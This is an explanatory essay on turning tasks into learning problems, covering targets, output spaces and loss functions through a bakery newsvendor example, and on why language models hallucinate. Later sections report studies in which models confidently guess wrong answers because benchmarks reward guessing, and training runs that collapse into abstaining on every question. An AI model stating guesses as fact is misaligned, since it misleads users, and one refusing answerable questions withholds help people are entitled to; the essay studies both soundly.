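# Choosing a Model's Outputs and Loss Function to Match Success in Use

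## What does a team choose when it turns a task into a learning problem?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a spam filter, a programmer collects emails that people have marked as spam or harmless. The programmer then runs a procedure called training, which adjusts a general-purpose formula until its answers match the marks as closely as possible. The adjusted formula is the model, which is then used to classify new emails that nobody has marked. When every training example comes with an answer, this is called supervised learning.

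Few tasks start out as learning problems. A retailer may want fewer customers to leave, or a hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care. Neither goal comes with a set of right answers or a formula for how bad a wrong answer is, so the team has to supply both. The retailer will later judge the result by its revenue and the hospital by its patients' health, and these may not improve even if the model scores well on the stored examples. How well the score matches these outcomes depends largely on choices the team makes before training starts.

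### A bakery's daily order

Take a bakery that must decide each evening how many loaves to bake for the next day. Demand tomorrow will be 80, 100 or 120 loaves, with a probability of 0.3 for each, or 200 loaves, with a probability of 0.1. Every leftover loaf costs the bakery 1. Every sale that it misses because the shelf is empty costs 4. If it bakes q loaves and customers want d, the day's cost is:

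cost(q, d) = 1 × max(q − d, 0) + 4 × max(d − q, 0)

So if the bakery makes 100 loaves, a demand of 80 costs it 20 and a demand of 120 costs it 80.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) gives the general form, in which a firm places an order before it knows the demand, then incurs one cost for each unit short or another for each unit left over. Real bakeries face this problem daily, and *A data-driven newsvendor problem* (2019) compares ways of solving it on till data from a large German bakery chain.

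The example states the probabilities, but a real bakery does not know them. It hopes a model can use till records, a calendar and a weather forecast to predict what sort of day tomorrow will be. Even if the bakery knew the probabilities exactly, it would still have to decide how much to order, because the best order depends on the two costs as well as on demand.

### The chain of choices

A team makes six choices to turn the goal of running the bakery well into a working model. The last column of the table gives the common pattern, though real projects follow it less neatly.

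| Choice | What it is | In the bakery | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success measure | The quantity by which the organisation judges the system in use | Money lost on leftovers and missed sales | Owners and managers |
| Target | The recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, also called the label | Loaves sold, or an estimate of loaves wanted | Data scientists and business analysts, from the data at hand |
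| Output space | The set of answers that the model may give | One number, a probability for each level of demand, an order, or "ask the baker" | Data scientists |
| Loss function | The formula that scores each answer against the target during training | Squared error, absolute error, or the bakery's own costs | Data scientists, often by accepting a default |
| Decision rule | The step from an answer to an action | Bake the forecast, or the forecast plus a margin | Product managers and engineers |
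| Offline metric | A score on stored data, before anyone uses the model | Average error, or average cost, over last winter | Data scientists |

The choices of output, loss function and decision rule depend on one another. If the model gives a single forecast of demand, the decision rule has to account for a missed sale costing four times as much as a leftover loaf. If the loss function already includes those costs, the bakery can simply bake the number of loaves the model gives. The *Metrics and scoring* guide for the software library scikit-learn separates predicting from decision making for this reason. A team that skips the second step gets the library's default cut-off, which isn't based on the team's costs.

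A team has to choose the target its model will predict, and the quantity it has recorded may not be the one it needs. When a bakery sells out at noon, its sales records show how much it baked, but not how much more later customers would have bought. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) studies this situation, in which a firm has data on past sales but not past demand. *Adaptive Data Fusion for Multi-task Non-smooth Optimization* (2022) uses records from 35 stores of a bakery chain and treats sales as demand, on the grounds that the stores usually held plenty of stock. In *Making the Newsvendor Smart* (2020), Seubert, Stein and colleagues worked with a chain of 40 shops and first reconstructed the demand missing from the sales data. Either choice may suit the shops it was made for. But if a bakery never bakes more than 120 loaves a day, a model trained on its raw sales cannot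 learn whether customers would have bought 200 on some days.

### Who makes the choices

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a chain of this kind in a corporate data science team, which one of the two researchers observed for six months. A subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A project manager set the goal of improving the quality of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The business staff then defined a good lead as one that the particular dealer would finance. The data scientists ruled out that target because few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The company did have approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and its business analysts knew a rule of thumb that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The task became sorting leads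 into those above 500 and those below.

The manager had wanted dealers to stay, but the data scientist ended up trying to tell scores just under 500 from scores just over it. The models did slightly better than chance at best, and the company halted the project. The change of target would also have affected borrowers. Under the first version, most leads would have gone to the dealer most likely to finance them, but under the second, a person below 500 might never have reached a dealer.

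This kind of improvisation seems to be normal. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they arrive at a target. The interviewees weighed a target's validity (whether it captures the concept they care about) against how well a model can predict it, how simple it is, whether it carries over to other sites, and what resources it takes. They were more willing to compromise on validity than on prediction. One used a fixed cut-off of 0.7 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, to decide whether a project should go ahead. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, but the paper's explanation is plausible. It is easier to be strict about predictive performance because it comes as a single number and validity does not.

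Published methods give teams little help in choosing a learning task. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 approaches to turning a business problem into a machine learning specification. Most list the learning task as something the team should produce, but only four give even partial guidance on how to derive it, and none does so systematically. One of the four, SmartML, automatically picks a good classification algorithm, but only after somebody has decided that classification is the right task.

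Managers do not always have the success measure available either. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes two projects by the same developers at a fashion company. The first, a tool for distributing products to shops, succeeded. It served about ten specialists who had one boss and saw the task as central to their work. The second, which aimed to raise the ratio of sales to payroll costs in stores, failed. It involved nearly 200 store managers, who often thought that ratio peripheral to running a shop. The stores also differed considerably from one another, so it is impossible to tell from two projects which difference was decisive. Still, developers have no formal authority over the people whose knowledge they need, and those people have little reason to help with a measure they do not care about.

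### Training, and how a loss differs from a metric

Once a team has settled the target, the output space and the loss function, it can state precisely what training does. Let xᵢ be the information about example i (for the bakery, the weekday and the weather), let yᵢ be its target, and let f(xᵢ) be the model's answer. The loss function L turns each pair of target and answer into a number, with higher numbers for worse answers. The average loss over n examples is:

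R(f) = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

The lecture slides of Introduction to Machine Learning call the average loss over the training examples the empirical risk and define the best model as the one that minimizes it. A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, and the usual training procedures change them in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss.

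Which model is best depends on the loss function L. Suppose demand on three days was 80, 100 and 200 loaves. Model A forecasts 100 every day and model B forecasts 130. Under absolute error, the size of the miss, A averages 40 and B averages 50, so A is better. Under squared error, A averages about 3,467 and B about 2,767, so B is better, because squaring gives great weight to A's one miss of 100 loaves.

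A metric also scores answers, often with the same formula as the loss, but it is used differently. Keras' *Metrics*, the documentation of a widely used library, defines a metric as a function used to judge a model, with results that are not used in training. The bakery's natural metric is cost. If the bakery bakes whatever the model forecasts, A costs it 140 a day over those three days and B costs it 120. Training with absolute error would pick A, even though B costs less.

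A team should probably train a model on the same measure it will use to judge it, where that is possible. For scores on stored data, scikit-learn similarly recommends using the scoring function the business supplies, if there is one, and otherwise choosing a function that suits the quantity to be forecast and using it for both training and evaluation. This still leaves a gap between the score and the success measure, because a success measure can seldom be used as a loss.

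The outcome a team wants may be hard to train on directly because training needs a score for every example, many times over, and the outcome may take too long to arrive. A clothing firm that wants to sell 70% of what it makes, an example from Google's *Framing an ML problem*, learns whether it succeeded long after choosing the designs. The outcome may also depend on other people. A model may correctly predict which customers are about to leave, but revenue rises only if someone makes them an offer and they accept it, and the records rarely show what would have happened otherwise. Zinkevich, in Google's guide *Rules of Machine Learning*, therefore advises teams to train first on behaviour that they can observe directly and trace to something the system did, such as a click on a link that it ranked. He advises against starting with whether the user came back the next day, but considers that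 useful for deciding whether to launch. He also advises against trying to learn users' happiness or the company's health directly at all.

The third obstacle is that training in small steps works only if a small change in the parameters produces a small change in the loss, and many success measures don't behave that way. For example, a filter may label an email as spam when its score passes 0.5. A training step that raises a spam email's score from 0.40 to 0.45 is progress, but the filter still lets the email through, so the number of mistakes stays the same. That number is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, so it gives no direction for adjusting the parameters. Teams normally train on a smoother formula, called a surrogate loss, which falls when the score rises to 0.45.

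The bakery is an easy case on all three points. It knows its costs by closing time, at least when bread is left over. Its order has little effect on that day's demand, and the cost changes gradually with the number of loaves. But the figure of 4 for a missed sale depends on a guess about how many disappointed customers will never come back.

### Where the chain can break

A team can get every later step right and still fail because the target is wrong. A video service that wants to recommend useful videos has no record of usefulness, so it needs a proxy target, a recorded quantity that stands in for the missing one. Google warns that a service that trains on clicks will promote clickbait. A team can also choose the wrong target because it doesn't know what the business needs. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* quotes a report's example of managers who ask for an algorithm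 to set a product's price. They need the price with the greatest profit margin, but a data science team without that context may well look for the price that sells the most items.

Even when the target is sound, the loss can reward the wrong answers. Google gives the example of a service that caches a video, so as to deliver it quickly, only if its model predicts at least 30 views. If the video goes on to get exactly 30, forecasts of 28 and 32 have the same loss, but only the forecast of 32 would have put the video in the cache. A data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues described a more serious problem with a model that marked essays on a six-point scale. The team had tuned it to the field's most prominent measure of agreement between markers. The resulting model almost never awarded a six, even though some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts to get one, so the team changed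 the metric.

The last break comes at deployment, when the model meets people and conditions that were not in the stored data. Another interviewee had a model that predicted the results of celiac disease tests with good accuracy. But only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, and the clinic meant to use the model on everyone. No score on the stored data could have revealed the problem, and the team dropped the project when it found no solution. A prediction can also come too late to act on. Google's *Measuring success* describes a hypothetical model that predicts departing customers with 95% quality without changing revenue, perhaps because it identifies them only in their last seven days, when an offer no longer works. The guide recommends trying the model early on a small share of users, typically 1%, and tracking the business metric directly.

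A team also needs a baseline, a simple method that often involves no learning, to judge whether the model was worth the effort, which none of these checks shows. Zinkevich suggests ranking apps by their number of installs before training anything, and estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a simple heuristic will bring half the gain that machine learning would. Seubert and colleagues used the bakery chain's human planners as their comparison and found cost savings of up to 30%. In the example above, a bakery that makes 100 loaves every day, whatever the weather, loses 70 a day on average. A model that reduces the loss to 68 improves on that baseline by only 2 a day, however accurate its forecasts look.

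## What should the model be allowed to output?

A model for the bakery could label tomorrow "busy" or "quiet", forecast 110 loaves, or give a probability for each level of demand. This choice of output space limits how people can use the model later. A user can turn the probabilities into a forecast, and the forecast into a label, but can't recover the forecast from the label or the probabilities from the forecast.

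| Output | Example | What it lets a user do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | "Busy" or "quiet" | Act at once, if each class has an obvious action | Whether it was a close call |
| Number | 110 loaves | Plan a quantity and add a margin | How far demand may stray from the forecast |
| Probability distribution | 0.3 for 80 loaves, 0.3 for 100, and so on | Work out the average cost of any order | The decision itself, which needs a further step |
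| Ranking | Customers sorted by how likely they are to buy | Pick the top 500 when the budget covers 500 letters | Whether the 500th customer is worth a stamp |
| Structured object | A sentence, a program or a proof | Use the parts, and sometimes check them | Often a simple way to grade it, since many answers may be right |
| Action | Bake 120 loaves | Carry it out | The reasons, so new costs mean new training |

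With the bakery's four probabilities, the average demand is 110 loaves. Baking 110 costs 60 a day on average, while baking 120 costs 50, because missed sales are expensive. If the owner later decides that a missed sale costs 1 instead of 4, the best order falls to 100. The owner can work out both orders from the same four probabilities, but would have to retrain a model that outputs only the order.

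A structured output can include evidence for its answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a short program is correct. A model that answers "buggy" must also give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. One program was meant to return the nth term of an arithmetic progression but used n − 2 instead of n − 1. On the input (1, 5, 2) it returns 7 instead of 9, so anyone can confirm the bug by running the code. The answer "correct" can't be confirmed this way, because passing tests doesn't prove that a program has no bugs.

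### What a yes-or-no target loses

Choosing a model's output often involves choosing how to record the target. AWS's *Formulating the Problem*, a guide to a machine learning service that Amazon has since closed to new users, describes a firm that will manufacture a product only if enough people are likely to buy it. The firm could predict the number of purchases, or only whether there will be more than 10. The guide warns that recording past sales only as above 10 or not loses valuable information.

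If a firm converts sales figures into labels for whether each product sold more than 10 units, a product that sold 11 gets the same label as one that sold 4,000, while products that sold 10 and 11 get different labels. If the firm's costs rise and it now needs 25 sales to break even, neither the old labels nor a well-estimated probability of selling more than 10 shows which products would have broken even. The firm needs the original sales figures to find out, and it may not have kept them.

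Medical statisticians have measured this kind of loss. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* works through a trial in which the true averages of two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. Comparing the measured averages requires 526 patients per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the researchers record only whether each patient passed a threshold, they need about 60% more patients, even with the best possible threshold. *Improving power in PSA response analyses of metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer trials* re-analyses 78 datasets in which a patient counts as responding when a blood measurement passes a threshold. Using the measurement itself to estimate the same response rate was equivalent to a median increase in sample size of 103.2%. So an analysis can use the full measurements even when the final question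 is yes or no. The manufacturer can likewise train the model on sales and then calculate the chance of passing 10.

A cruder target can make a model easier to train. Clark (2023), in *Target Variable Engineering*, took 30 numeric targets from Airbnb, Kickstarter and Yelp, such as a listing's price, and made a yes-or-no version of each by splitting it at its average. Clark then searched at random for good training settings. The yes-or-no models needed about 6 trials on average to reach 95% of their best validation score, while the numeric models needed about 87. The yes-or-no models' performance also held up better with less training data. But Clark compared each model only with its own best score, and the two kinds of model were scored on different scales. A yes-or-no model that gets near its best score quickly may still be less useful to someone who needs the price.

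### Why probabilities outlast a change in costs

Suppose a model gives three patients probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 of having a disease. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 labels the first two "no". *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), an essay from Vanderbilt University's biostatistics department, argues that this makes the decision too early, by somebody who doesn't know the consequences of each choice. The best choice for the patient at 0.4 may be another test. If a safer drug makes treatment worthwhile at 0.3, a doctor can apply the new cut-off to the old probabilities, but not to the classes, which don't distinguish the patient at 0.4 from the patient at 0.1. The teaching notes *Decisions* point out that there may also be more than two treatments to choose from, even though the disease is either present or absent.

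Hard classes also depend heavily on how common each outcome was in the training data. In the essay's example, a sample has 1,000 patients with a disease and 1,000,000 without. A classifier that labels everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time but identifies none of the ill patients. Analysts sometimes discard healthy cases to balance the sample, but a classifier built for a population that is half ill won't suit one where the disease is rare. A probability model often needs only an adjustment to its overall level when the disease rate changes.

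This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the patients given a 0.4 probability of disease turn out to have it. Teams encourage calibration by training with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the model outputs the true probabilities.

The essay accepts hard classes for tasks such as reading printed letters, where each character has one right answer and ambiguous cases are rare. That seems right. It also accepts that a marketer with a fixed budget can take the customers at the top of a ranking, though it assumes the ranking is built from probabilities. A team loses nothing by storing the probabilities too, and they will be useful when the budget changes.

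### Predicting a number by choosing among bins

Having a model output a distribution can improve a numerical forecast even when the user keeps only the distribution's average. The team divides the target's range into bins and has the model give each bin a probability, as if the bins were classes. It trains the model with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which is low when the model puts a high probability on the right bin. To get a single number, the team multiplies each bin's midpoint by its probability and adds up the results. In *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification*, Stewart, Bach and Berthet (2025) call it surprising that this often beats training with squared error, because cross-entropy is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on nearby bins or distant ones.

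Much depends on how the team converts a recorded number into a target for the bins. Say the bins are centred on every twentieth loaf and demand was 107:

- A one-hot target puts all the probability on the nearest bin, 100. The other 7 loaves vanish, an error that *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a projection bias.
- A two-hot target puts 0.65 on 100 and 0.35 on 120, which averages to exactly 107.
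- A smoothed target spreads a bell curve over several bins around 107, which brings back some sense of distance.

The strongest results come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Many such systems include a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced squared error with smoothed bins in the value function. Performance rose by 30% on Atari games with one type of large network and by 67% on a robotic manipulation task. They attribute the benefit mainly to better handling of noisy targets that change as the system learns. In *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) conclude that the gain comes from easier optimisation rather than from the extra information in a distribution. *RN-D* (2026) applies bins to actions,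 so that the model picks one for each dimension of a continuous movement.

Predicting bins does not by itself improve results, which also depend on how the target is spread across the bins. *Start Classifying* (2026) compares value functions for language models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. With squared error, the average score over five sets of competition problems was 15.88. One-hot bins lowered it to 14.86, while two-hot targets raised it to 17.55 and smoothed targets to 18.74.

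The case for replacing squared error is weaker on ordinary tabular data. Stewart and colleagues report an average improvement of 25% over squared error when the model also learns the bins. But *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 objectives on 41 datasets, with up to 100 tuning trials, and found that most did not consistently beat a well-tuned squared error. Smoothed bins cut the error of a plain network by a median of 0.65%, with 19 wins and 5 losses, but lost more often than they won on a stronger network called TabPack. Quantile loss, which trains the model to predict several cut points of the distribution, won more often than it lost on all four networks, though its median gains were only about half a percent. The two studies used different data and models, but careful tuning of the baseline probably explains part of the gap between their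 results.

Bins also seem to help when some values of the target are much rarer than others. *A step towards understanding why classification helps regression* (2023) finds that adding a classification loss to the usual regression loss helps most in this case. For a table of steady, plentiful data, a team can reasonably start with squared error and try the alternatives later.

### When a model should decline to answer

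An output space can also include "I don't know" or a referral to a person, which researchers call abstention. Whether a model should abstain depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −L. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

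Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, so when p is greater than L(1 − p). Adding Lp to both sides gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore:

answer only if p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

The table works this out for four penalties, and for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
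| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | Abstain |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model scores better on average by answering than by abstaining whenever its answer has some chance of being right. With a penalty of 9, one error cancels nine correct answers, so answering is better only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

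An examiner can get the same behaviour without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention. If t is 0.75, a candidate should answer only when more than 75% sure. Researchers usually credit the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. It works only if the model's estimate of p is accurate. A model that estimates 90% but is right only 60% of the time will keep answering under a penalty of 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

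### Why language models guess

Chatbots often state falsehoods with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces this to two losses that don't match what users want.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and the loss for this task pulls its probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. The model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If the text normally gives a date after "was born on", the model will learn to give a date there too, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen. For each of these people, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

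How often this happens depends on how many facts the model has missed. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed from the number of items that appear in it exactly once. If many facts have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to argue that the hallucination rate after this stage should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

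The proof turns the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. When half of the test statements are true and half are false, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as this classifier misjudges a statement. If no classifier could tell true birthdays from false ones, the model can't avoid generating false birthdays.

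"At least 20%" is rounded, because the theorem subtracts some corrections that shrink as the data grow. If one-offs make up 20% of 100 million training examples, the formula gives an error rate of at least about 18%, but with one million examples the minimum is only about 8%. The minimum is lower still if the model is badly calibrated. The theorem also covers only the first stage of training, and later stages can teach a model to hold back. It doesn't explain every hallucination either. Models have often invented references even though most publications are mentioned several times online, and Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because the models represent publications poorly internally.

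The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, and its criterion for a statement is whether it is valid. This work extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala in which, according to *Innovation* (2026), a fact is whatever the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

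The other loss comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so L = 0 and abstaining never scores better than guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while admitting ignorance has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer containing some hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

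Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. o4-mini is more accurate but makes nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost 0.1, GPT-5-mini would score higher, with 13.9 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's 12.9. If an error lost a full point, both models would score below zero, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know".

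### Telling the model how it will be graded

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large. GPT-5-mini had been declining questions that it could sometimes get right. When they told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that only correct answers count, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

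The main experiment tested four of the leading models of February 2026 on the SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple check against hallucination. In the check, the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score per question without the check and then with it.

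| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

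The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who judges models by accuracy has a reason to leave it out. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the check raises every model's score, whether or not the question states the penalty. Stating the penalty also changes how the models answer without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the 1-point penalty. But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering questions they should have declined.

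The column for L = 0 with the rule stated is weaker evidence than it looks. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so for that case the researchers changed the check and had the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 there show that a second attempt helps a little, not that scoring by accuracy no longer discourages abstention. The experiment also covers only one benchmark of short questions, with each model on its default settings and no allowance for differences in cost. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely attach a scoring rule to their questions, so a model that behaves well under a stated penalty may still misjudge how much an error matters in an ordinary conversation.

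### Training models to abstain

Stating a penalty for errors doesn't always lead models to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. This seems to conflict with the SimpleQA results, in which models abstained more as the stakes rose. The difference may be due to the questions. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, which a model may recognise that it lacks, whereas a long calculation can look complete even when it contains a mistake.

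Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into training, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, raising L from 0 to 10 cut a small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. But the model then abstained on 34% of the problems, and its share of correct answers fell from nearly 89% to about 63%. Setting L to 1 gave a much better tradeoff, with 6.25% wrong and 87.6% correct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining gives similar control.

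A model trained this way has one penalty built in, so, as with a model that outputs a hard class, the team needs another model when the harm from an error changes. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a single model with the penalty given in its prompt, but it responded only weakly to the penalty and did not match models trained separately for each one. They had more success passing each question along a chain of models, from the most likely to abstain to the least, until one answered. On MATH, the chain reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 queries per problem.

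Training can also make a model abstain too often. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that abstained on everything. Bottman and Oblomkov offer an explanation. They study a training method that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early on, the model is poor at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't, so whether it scores better by answering or abstaining depends on its overall success rate p. If p is below the threshold t, abstaining earns more on average, and training pushes the model to abstain on everything before it can learn to make that distinction.

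They tested this on grade-school mathematics with a model that was right 70% of the time when it answered. That rate corresponds to a penalty of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. No run with a milder penalty collapsed into abstaining, while every run collapsed when the penalty was harsh enough. A run with a penalty slightly above 2.3 can avoid collapse, because the model's answers improve during training and may become accurate enough. Something similar may have happened to Mohamadi and colleagues' model with a penalty of 10. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% of them by step 300.

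As a remedy, Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with generous terms for answering and tightening them once the model has improved. They tried this on a related task in formal logic, where a model could receive a guaranteed reward for an unchecked verdict or a larger one for a verdict with a valid proof. After a generous start, the model gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time in three runs. When the same model was trained on the final terms throughout, its rate of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% and never recovered beyond 47%.

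A team can also leave the language model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared both approaches on factual questions in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). On a set of trivia questions, the baseline released an answer whenever the model's calibrated confidence was high enough. It answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong, while the trained selector answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. Training the language model itself with reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. A selector is also easier to adapt, because a team can retrain it or move its threshold without changing the language model. However, Terven and colleagues consider reliable abstention across different datasets an unsolved problem.

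## What does each loss function teach a model to predict?

A forecast of tomorrow's demand has to summarize four possible outcomes in one number, and several summaries are reasonable. The loss function determines which one is best. Given the same data, squared error leads the bakery to bake 110 loaves and absolute error leads it to bake 100, but baking 120 would best suit its real costs.

### From squared error to the mean

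Suppose average demand is m and the model forecasts x. On a day with demand Y the error is Y − x, which splits into two parts, Y − m and m − x. Squaring their sum and averaging over all possible demands gives:

average of (Y − x)² = average of (Y − m)² + (m − x)²

Squaring also produces a term 2(Y − m)(m − x), but its average is zero because the differences from the mean cancel out. The first part of the result measures how much demand varies, which the forecast can't change. The second part is zero only if x = m, so the best forecast under squared error is the mean. For the bakery, the mean is 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 120 + 0.1 × 200 = 110 loaves.

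A model that takes the weekday and the weather as inputs learns to predict the average demand on days with the same weekday and weather, as far as its data and formula allow.

### From the bakery's costs to a quantile

To find the cheapest order, consider what one more loaf does. Suppose the bakery plans to bake q loaves and thinks about adding another. If demand is q or less, the extra loaf goes to waste and costs 1. If demand is higher, it prevents a missed sale and saves 4. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q. The extra loaf changes the average cost by:

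1 × F(q) − 4 × (1 − F(q)) = 5F(q) − 4

This is negative as long as F(q) is below 0.8. From 100 loaves up to 120, F(q) is 0.6, so each extra loaf lowers the average cost by 1. From 120 onwards F(q) is 0.9, and each extra loaf raises the cost by 0.5. The bakery should therefore stop at 120, the 0.8 quantile of demand, which is the smallest order that covers demand with a probability of at least 0.8. The full sums behind the average costs given earlier agree:

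- 100 loaves: 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 400 = 70
- 110 loaves: 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 360 = 60
- 120 loaves: 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 320 = 50

In general, the right quantile is the cost of a missed sale divided by the sum of the two costs, which here is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the two costs are equal, the quantile is 0.5, the median. Absolute error charges 1 for each loaf too many or too few, so it teaches a model to predict the median. The bakery's median demand is 100, because demand is at most 80 with a probability of 0.3 and at most 100 with a probability of 0.6.

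| Loaves | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,240 | **22** | 70 |
| 110 | **1,140** | 24 | 60 |
| 120 | 1,240 | 26 | **50** |

The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, can train a model to predict any quantile α. The loss is α for each unit by which the forecast is too low and 1 − α for each unit by which it is too high. With α = 0.8, these weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which are the bakery's costs divided by five. Dividing every cost by the same number doesn't change which order is cheapest, so a model trained with this loss learns to output the order itself.

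Squared error with the penalty for low forecasts multiplied by four teaches a model to predict a different summary, called an expectile. For the bakery, the expectile is about 131 loaves, at an average cost of about 55, because squaring still gives too much weight to the rare day when demand is 200.

### Losses for probabilities

If the model outputs a probability for each outcome, the usual choice is log loss, the same formula as the cross-entropy used for bins. The loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of p and the model states q. The average loss is:

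−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Its slope is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p, so the best prediction is the true probability. The same holds for more than two outcomes. With natural logarithms, forecasting the bakery's true probabilities gives an average log loss of 1.31, while forecasting 0.25 for every level of demand gives 1.39. Forecasting 0.33 for each of the three ordinary levels and 0.01 for 200 loaves gives 1.46. The probabilities for the ordinary levels are close to the true ones, but on the one day in ten when demand is 200 loaves, the loss is 4.6.

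Squared error also teaches a model to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event recorded as 1 or 0, because the mean of ones and zeros is the share of ones. Forecasters call this loss the Brier score. Absolute error doesn't work for this, because the median of ones and zeros is a one or a zero. For a patient with a 40% chance of disease, the best prediction under absolute error is 0. A model trained on absolute error would therefore learn to predict 0 or 1, even if it could output any number in between.

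### What happens when the score doesn't match the forecast

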